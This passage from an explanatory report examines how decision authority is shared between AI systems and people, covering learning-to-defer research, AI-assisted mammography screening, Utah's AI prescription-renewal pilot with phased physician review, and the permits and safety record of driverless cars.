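| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
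| 85% of such images | 37.8% | 16.2% | 45.9% | Radiologist |
| 60% of such images | 43.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% | Software |

Both outcomes match the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that they always will if the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any rule. Under those conditions, minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the number of real mistakes, a property called consistency.

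### Why the model's confidence is not enough

Chow's rejection rule sends a case to the expert when the model's confidence is below a cut-off, regardless of how likely the expert is to be right. Suppose the model's confidence is 80% on each of two X-rays. The radiologist knows the first patient's history and has a 95% chance of being right about that X-ray, but only a 60% chance on the second. Because the model's confidence is the same for both, the rule sends either both X-rays to the radiologist or neither. Average accuracy is 80% if the model decides both and 77.5% if the radiologist does. Sending only the first to the radiologist gives 87.5%.

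For their eye photographs, Raghu and colleagues estimated the doctors' chance of error separately and compared it with the software's. With perfect estimates, this method would follow the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier still learns without regard to the expert. A small model, or one with little data, can't be good at everything and may use its capacity on cases the expert would have handled. In 200 simulated problems with very simple models, training the classifier and rejector together beat comparing confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average. To get this result, Mozannar and Sontag had to stop the classifier from learning from cases the expert got right, which gives up consistency.

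Joint training had a smaller advantage with human answers. On a collection of small photographs labelled by crowd workers, it reached 96.3% accuracy, while comparing confidences reached 95.1%, about the same as an average worker alone.

Mozannar and Sontag also used a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, but with a simulated radiologist. In one version, this expert was always right if the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. Joint training did better than comparing confidences for all five conditions tested, and both did better than using the model's confidence alone. Real radiologists' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern, so the gain in a hospital could be much smaller.

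Deferral can also make errors less fair. In a test on hate speech, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert, but it grew to 45 when the software chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their confidences. A hospital would therefore need to measure the combined error rate of doctor and software for each group of patients, since it can't be inferred from their separate rates.

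### Estimating the doctor's chance of being right

The share for deferring should also be usable to calculate how likely the expert is to be right. In the first row of the table, $0.459/(1-0.459)$ gives the radiologist's 85%. But training doesn't prevent the share from exceeding one half, and the formula then gives a probability above 100%. A share of 0.6, for example, would give 150%.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) found such impossible estimates for 39.4% of 10,000 test images. The software may still defer the right cases, but a hospital couldn't use the estimates for a rule such as "get a second radiologist if the first is less than 90% likely to be right".

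Their repair trains a separate yes-or-no estimate for each diagnosis and another for whether the expert will be right. This reduced the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the 2020 method when its impossible estimates were capped at 100%. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) later traced the fault to a loss that treats diagnosing and deferring symmetrically. They showed that an asymmetric loss can keep softmax and still give valid probabilities.

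### Guarantees for simpler models

The consistency guarantee does not cover models that can represent only some rules, and every model a hospital could buy has this limit. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem that a very simple classifier and rejector could together solve perfectly. On that problem, training with the 2020 loss gave 89.1% accuracy, and training with the yes-or-no version gave 91.8%. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can reliably find even a slightly useful pair of such simple functions, even when a perfect pair exists. An exact search is possible but practical only for moderately sized problems.

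They therefore proposed a new loss:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\Big(s_y(x)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,s_\perp(x)\Big)$$

With the new loss, the software can either learn the diagnosis or defer when the expert is right. Suppose the expert is right and the software gives deferring a share of 0.98 and each of two diagnoses 0.01. The new loss is 0.02, whereas the 2020 loss is 4.63 and keeps pushing the software to learn a diagnosis it doesn't need. The new loss reached 97.9% on the constructed problem. Mao, Mohri and Zhong, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, later proved that the new loss also has the original kind of consistency, a question Mozannar and colleagues had been unable to settle.

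These improvements matter less on real X-rays. Mozannar and colleagues tested the methods on about 4,000 chest images, using real radiologists' answers. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the new loss gave 91.3% accuracy and comparing confidences gave 90.5%. For a collapsed lung, comparing confidences gave 97.8% and the new loss 97.6%. They recommend trying the simpler method, comparing confidences, first.

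A jointly trained model may also be very inaccurate on the cases it defers, because it has learned to rely on the radiologist for them. This makes it a poor substitute when no radiologist is available. Mozannar and colleagues offer a setting that makes the model learn those cases too, but the new guarantee no longer holds under that setting. A hospital with one radiologist on call at night might reasonably choose it anyway.

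### Several experts, changing staff and language models

Most hospitals have more than one radiologist. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) gives the software a separate option for each expert and a way to choose a group of them to consult. When the software uses softmax, a poor estimate for one expert can distort the estimates for the others. Adding experts also does not always help. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) examines underfitting, in which software with several experts to choose from fails to learn its task well enough.

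Finding out what each doctor is good at is also expensive. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that uses a small number of an expert's real answers to predict that expert's answers on a large set of images, then trains the system on the predictions. The system came close to the accuracy it would have had with complete records, even for experts it had not seen before. The method assumes that an expert treats similar images alike, which would not hold for a doctor whose mistakes depend on tiredness.

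Staff also change from shift to shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with software that keeps learning while the available experts vary. One test used answers from three groups of people, altered so that each group was knowledgeable about four of ten kinds of object. The software learned to send images to suitable groups, and the experts it chose were substantially more accurate than experts picked at random. All of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, so we can infer little from it about how quickly such software could learn a new radiologist's strengths.

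With large language models, the model usually already exists, and retraining it could take weeks or months. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues) therefore leaves the model as it is and trains only the part that decides where to send each case. The "experts" can be larger models, with a penalty for the computing power each one uses. A small model could answer routine questions and pass harder ones to a more accurate but slower system. The paper's guarantees are mathematical, and its experiments used small images, not text.

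### CoDoC: adding deferral to a finished product

Hospitals face a similar obstacle because they often cannot alter the AI systems they buy. CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, works around this. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

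CoDoC learns from past cases without using the images. For each case it needs only the diagnostic AI's score (from 0 for certainly healthy to 1 for certainly diseased), the clinician's opinion and the true result. From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician tends to do better at each score, with an adjustable balance between missed disease and false alarms. Because cancers are rare in screening, it smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule. Typically, the AI decides when its score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides in between.

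The largest test used the records of 25,856 women screened in England, where two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Human readings per woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
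| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to two readers, it did slightly better than current practice with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the percentages in the table imply about 20%. They also describe the last arrangement as more accurate than two readers. It produced fewer false positives but missed about three more cancers in every hundred, which many screening programmes would not accept to save readers' time.

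CoDoC also worked with another company's AI on American mammograms. It matched radiologists' detection rate, correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer instead of 84.5%, and cut readings by 53%. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial AI systems that used chest X-rays to decide who needed a sputum test, on data from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Deferring some cases to radiologists reduced false alarms for three of the systems but brought no significant gain for the two best. Those two still gained almost nothing when the researchers let CoDoC defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases themselves, which should have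 given it an unfair advantage. For them, no rule based only on the AI's score could have made much use of the radiologists, though a rule that also used the image might have.

The evidence on unfamiliar conditions is encouraging. The breast-screening AI was less accurate on a new American population, but adjusting CoDoC with local cases made the combination of AI and radiologists better than either alone. In the English data, CoDoC had no information about age, yet it deferred to the human reader more often for women over 70, for whom the AI performed worse. It was still worse than the human reader at clearing healthy women in that group.

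Dvijotham and Cemgil acknowledge in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) that all of CoDoC's results come from historical records and that nobody used the system in a clinic. This is a large limitation because the radiologists in those records had read every image. If they saw only the third that the software found difficult, they would see far fewer ordinary healthy scans and might judge the images they did see differently. The simulation also gives the software a great deal of authority, since no doctor would look at the other two thirds of the images.

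### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients, randomly assigning 105,934 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

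In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk examination and two read each high-risk one. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. Its only decision authority was over how many radiologists read each examination, and the radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests.

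| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the upper end of that range is just within the limit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. If the starting point is two readings per woman, that is a fall to about 1.1.

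The higher detection rate is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 instead of 5.0), but only 0.2 fewer women per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between that screening and the next. Ordinary screening might have caught some of the additional cancers at the next round, still in time to treat them, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be more convincing.

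The trial also cannot separate the effect of having fewer readers from the effect of giving those readers better information. A hospital that used the score to drop the second reader, without showing radiologists the suspicious areas, might save as much work but find fewer cancers.

Dividing work by Transpara's score is simpler than learning to defer, because the score estimates the patient's risk and not the radiologist's chance of being right. A hospital using it would therefore have two radiologists read an obvious cancer that either would have caught alone. But the hospital needs no record of each doctor's mistakes, and the rule doesn't change when a new radiologist arrives.

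Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, let AI add human review but not remove it. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This authority is safer to grant because an AI mistake can waste discussion time but cannot deprive a patient of a reading. However, it saves no work on the initial readings.

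### An eye test that needs no specialist

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A worker at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a specialist having to look at the photographs.

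The software has this authority for only one disease, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor to judge. The authorisation also excludes people who already have certain eye problems, such as persistent vision loss or previously diagnosed severe retinopathy. Regulators and the manufacturer therefore decided in advance which patients need a specialist from the start, whereas CoDoC would choose case by case.

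In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software correctly identified about 87% of people with more than mild retinopathy and about 90% of those without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would refer 87 of them, miss 13, and refer 90 people who don't have the disease. The specialist can correct those 90 errors at the next appointment. But no one reviews the 823 negative results, so the 13 missed patients may wait a year for another chance at diagnosis.

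A Swedish radiologist would at least have looked at their images. But this comparison slightly understates the eye test's value, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to a specialist. For a patient who would otherwise have had no examination, even a test that misses 13% of cases is a large improvement.

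## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would start handling prescription renewals for real patients. Physicians would check every renewal at first, and fewer as the evidence came in. Utah is gathering much of its evidence while the system is in use, whereas the manufacturer of the eye test ran a clinical trial before clinics could rely on its software.

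### What the AI may renew

US law lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions, so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax the state's rules for AI companies. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title is *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. For its 12-month term, the state's licensing division would not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals.

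The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list leaves out controlled substances. It also leaves out injectable drugs and antibiotics for short illnesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

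Patients first prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks this against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The AI must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. It must also pass on cases more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but the agreement doesn't specify those thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. A second Utah pilot, with Legion Health, has more concrete triggers, which the Utah Department of Commerce says include suicidality, signs of mania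 and pregnancy. An outside tester could pose as a pregnant patient to see whether Legion's AI stops, but would struggle to test an unspecified threshold.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders were among the authors. Even if the figure is right, treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months, so the evidence on renewals had to come from the pilot.

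### Three phases of review

The original agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three steps.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The AI has no decision authority over renewals until phase two. From then on, a physician might spot a mistake only after the patient has the pills. That matters little for most vitamins, but taking the wrong blood thinner for a few days could do serious harm.

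News reports differed on these numbers. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's January report said they would oversee the first 250 refills in total. A later Fierce Healthcare article, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, put the share reviewed in phase two at 10%. The signed agreement settles both points. It counts the first 250 patients across all drugs and requires review of every decision in phase two, with sampling only in phase three.

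The state has since changed the first of these rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. So Medical Economics was wrong about the original contract, but its description is close to the current rule.

The agreement also sets no minimum for any of its measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The office could therefore approve phase two at 91% agreement or refuse it at 99%. Legion, by contrast, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

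### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) highlighted that at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

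The 97% figure is a weaker test than the 91% figure because the second review could only raise the score. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, and any case where the second sided with the AI was counted as an agreement. Suppose two physicians each independently accept 70% of a much worse system's recommendations. That system would score 91% if one physician's acceptance were enough, but only 49% if both had to accept. If Utah had required both physicians to agree with the AI, Doctronic's score could not have been higher than 91%.

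Still, the second physicians sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputes, which suggests that many disputes were matters of judgement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Second reviews of disputed cases can't establish that by themselves, because they don't show how often two physicians would agree about the undisputed cases.

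The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company had a lot to gain from a high score, though the reviewers may have been honest. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI didn't ask about a symptom, both reviewers could approve the renewal without knowing anything was missing.

A useful baseline for the 91% is a system that recommends renewal for everyone. Physicians judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and the other 31% too cautious. If they would have approved renewal in those 31%, they would have agreed with the baseline system in about 74% of all cases ($0.72 \times 0.91 + 0.28 \times 0.31$). The AI was therefore telling some difficult cases from easy ones, though its 91% is only about 17 percentage points above the baseline.

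Too much caution is better than too little early on, and the state welcomed it. But each unnecessary escalation takes up a Doctronic physician's time, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving every case in which physicians thought the AI was too cautious would raise its renewal rate from 72% to about 81%. The retuned system would need new reviews, because the old ones don't show how well it handles the cases it used to escalate. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after buyers have approved it.

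After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are reassuring about the AI and the physicians together, but they are much weaker evidence of how the AI would do alone. The physicians could stop a bad renewal before it reached anyone, a problem Azevedo calls masking.

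An outside firm also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, citing hard limits that prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This conclusion applies better to honest patients than to people who lie to get a drug, and more people may lie once no physician is checking.

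### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review $n$ renewals and find no serious errors. If the AI's true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 250 reviews the limit is about 1.2%. A system above that limit would have a clean record less than one time in 20.

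The same 250 reviews provide far less evidence about any one drug. The formulary, or drug list, has nine classes, including five drugs that prevent blood clots in one class and about 40 drugs for the heart and circulation in another. The table assumes that reviews are spread evenly and find no errors.

| Evidence | Reviews | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All drugs, phases one and two | 1,250 | 0.24% |
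| All drugs, phase one | 250 | 1.2% |
| One of 5 drugs sharing 250 reviews | 50 | 5.8% |
| One of 40 drugs sharing 250 reviews | 6 | 39% |
| One of 190 drugs sharing 250 reviews | 1 | 95% |

In practice, popular drugs would get most of the reviews and some drugs would get none. If a drug accounts for one request in 200, there is a 29% chance that 250 requests don't include it.

Pooling the drugs makes sense for steps that are the same for every drug, such as matching a name to a pill bottle, but less sense for judging whether a bruise matters in someone taking a blood thinner. An AI could easily be good at the first and bad at the second, and the 1.2% limit would then be an average over drugs the AI handles very safely and drugs it doesn't.

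The state's amended rule is an improvement because each medication group now has to build its own record. If the groups match the nine classes in the formulary, phase one needs 2,250 reviews instead of 250. However, a group can still qualify mostly on reviews of a common drug, even if a rare drug in the same group has had few.

In the actual record, even by the generous 97% measure, physicians wanted more information in 3% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal. If that were 8 cases out of 250, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would be nearly 6%. Serious harm should be much rarer than these requests for information, which also makes it harder to detect. If one renewal in 2,000 led to a serious injury, 250 reviews would have an 88% chance of including no such case.

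Under Legion's stricter pass marks, a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, and almost no chance of then passing the second. But the second stage happens after the prescriptions have gone out, so patients would bear the risk while physicians discovered the problem.

The monthly checks in phase three are even weaker. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets ten of them wrong. A 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs would make better use of the same number of physicians.

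### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal is a new clinical decision that requires someone to consider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected that the state had not consulted them. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

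The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The officials saw no reason to suspend the pilot while a licensed physician was approving every renewal.

This was a good answer to the immediate danger, but it doesn't meet the board's main objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether that physician can be removed. The American College of Physicians focused on the later phases and argued that agreement rates alone can't show the AI is safe to use independently. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello saw meaningful safeguards in the plan. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

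Another problem is who answers for a mistake once the AI acts alone. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, which the office presents as a guarantee of accountability. But under the original agreement, the state will not discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", but the office told the company to remove it.

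### Renewing without the full medical record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but usually not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened since. A full medical record might show failing kidneys in someone taking metformin for diabetes, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. Critics wanted Doctronic's AI to have that record before it renewed a prescription.

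The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options: requiring either the record or a free video visit, requiring Doctronic to recommend these and note why patients decline, and making no change. The office chose the second option.

Its best argument is that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so they may have no useful record to retrieve. Some of them would go without their medicine, which can be more dangerous than an imperfect renewal. The office also points out that people already make such decisions with limited information. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without looking closely at recent tests.

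The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks, as the memo partly concedes. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. The pharmacist's emergency refill also covers only 30 days or the amount last dispensed, while Doctronic's AI can renew for 90 days. Medical records are also most useful in long-term illness, since the right dose may depend on how the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed over the past year.

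The office also argues that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most. But the same memo undercuts this claim by proposing sensible safeguards, including laboratory checks, for several drugs that were still on the formulary. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

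The state has since withdrawn Doctronic's authority over flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. It did not have to stop the rest of the pilot to do so. An organisation that grants authority drug by drug can withdraw it much more precisely.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness will provide physical therapy. The physical therapy is for women after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on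 to the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Nolla's AI will start treatments as well as continue them, and the state has set tighter conditions for it. It can prescribe only low-risk creams and similar skin products, only to adults, and must turn away anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To leave that stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must never have missed a condition that requires it to stop. The second requirement may matter more, because an agreement rate treats prescribing a cream to a pregnant patient as no worse than choosing a slightly different cream from the one a physician preferred.

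The newer rules also specify when to reduce the AI's authority. A severe injury or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's original agreement let the state end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it did not automatically restore full physician review.

Outside evaluators are meant to keep companies from only assessing themselves. Independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and test whether the safeguards work. New applicants will also face outside clinical and technical review before approval. The state had already begun an independent review of the data Doctronic reported. That review would be most useful if it included renewals that Doctronic's physicians had approved, since these never got a second opinion.

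Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants common standards for AI systems, similar to those for licensing doctors. Utah is considering a similar approach, including a supervised "digital residency". Because AI competence varies so much across tasks, an AI licence would need to list the tasks it covers, as a driverless car's permit lists the roads where it can drive.

In July, ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. By early December 2026, however, Utah had publicly confirmed only phase one, and there was no public sign that any medication group had advanced. The initial 12-month term ended in October. The state had said that continuing would require a new decision, but it does not appear to have announced one. If no group advanced, the AI has never issued a renewal without a physician's approval, and Utah still has no evidence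 of how it performs alone.

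## Driverless cars: authority limited by place and conditions

Regulators limit where and when a driverless car may decide for itself. In the first phase of Utah's trial, physicians approved each renewal before it took effect, but nobody can approve a car's decisions one at a time like that.

### Where a robotaxi may drive

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of places and conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permitted Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to use its cars beyond testing, with a safety driver on board. The permit covered parts of two counties, speeds up to 65 mph, and rain and light fog. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions the company's cars could handle, but Waymo was still working on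 snow.

The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must list the conditions in which its cars can't drive reliably and certify that they can't drive themselves outside their domain, the places and conditions they are designed for. It must also explain what a car will do if it leaves the domain during a trip. A car with no driver usually has to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. It may need to move out of traffic or continue to a safer place first.

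Limits on where a car may drive are much easier to enforce than limits on conditions, because a car can compare its position with a map but has to recognise a flooded road when it sees one. Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, reports that a Waymo drove onto a submerged road in San Antonio in April and ended up in a creek. Another got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta in May, and Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars. When flash floods hit the San Francisco Bay Area in November, Waymo paused its service until the water fell. A pause like that prevents many useful trips, but it doesn't rely on each car to judge how deep the water is.

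### What the driving levels mean

People often describe automated cars using levels set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The levels define who must drive and who must respond when the system can't continue.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds if the system can't continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | A person, who must supervise even if the car steers and brakes | The person, at any moment |
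| 3 | The system, within its domain | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

A higher automation level doesn't mean better driving. A shuttle that often collides with things on the only street where it is allowed to run could still be Level 4, while an excellent motorway system would be Level 2 if its driver had to keep watching the road. Anyone deciding how much authority to give a car therefore needs to know its level, its domain and its safety record.

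### California's permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs three DMV permits, one after another. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the stages, and the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the detailed testing requirements.

| Permit | What it allows | Main evidence for an ordinary car |
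| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a driver | Tests on public roads with a trained person at the wheel | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain |
| Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel and no paying passengers | 50,000 miles with a test driver, plus records of failures, collisions and hard braking |
| Deployment | Use by the public | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, plus similar records |

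At each stage, the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's utilities commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

The mileage requirement can't show much about crash risk. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, roughly the rate in Waymo's own comparisons, a car five times as dangerous would average one over the 50,000-mile test. It would still have a 37% chance of finishing without any. Most of the useful evidence has to come from the safety case and from more frequent events, such as hard braking.

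A company must apply again to add a new area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, or remove a weather restriction. It also needs an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. Over that distance, the car that is five times as dangerous would have a 61% chance of causing no injuries. New vehicle models, operating hours and SAE levels also require approval, but a software update alone is not listed, even though it could change how well a car drives everywhere.

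### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has extended its service by city, district and type of road. In July 2026 it planned to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). In September it began opening rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities by Compton's count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

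Waymo introduced freeway rides separately from rides on city streets. By November, it had offered them in only five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In Dallas, anyone could hail a car for a trip on city streets from August, but driverless freeway tests had not yet begun. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes those tests as the last step before freeway rides for the public.

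The domain's weather limits are harder to track. Denver gets plenty of snow, so Waymo's first winter of public service there should provide much better evidence than its earlier tests.

### Is it safer than a human driver?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An earlier company update, covering 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, put the reductions at 91% and 80%.

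Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the method in 2025. For the human baseline, they took the number of police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operated and divided it by the miles people drove there. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also raised the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

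That last adjustment favors Waymo, but if the 82% figure includes it, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74%. A better objection is that the baseline includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. That is the right baseline for asking whether replacing average drivers would prevent injuries, but the comparison doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, alert person in a new car.

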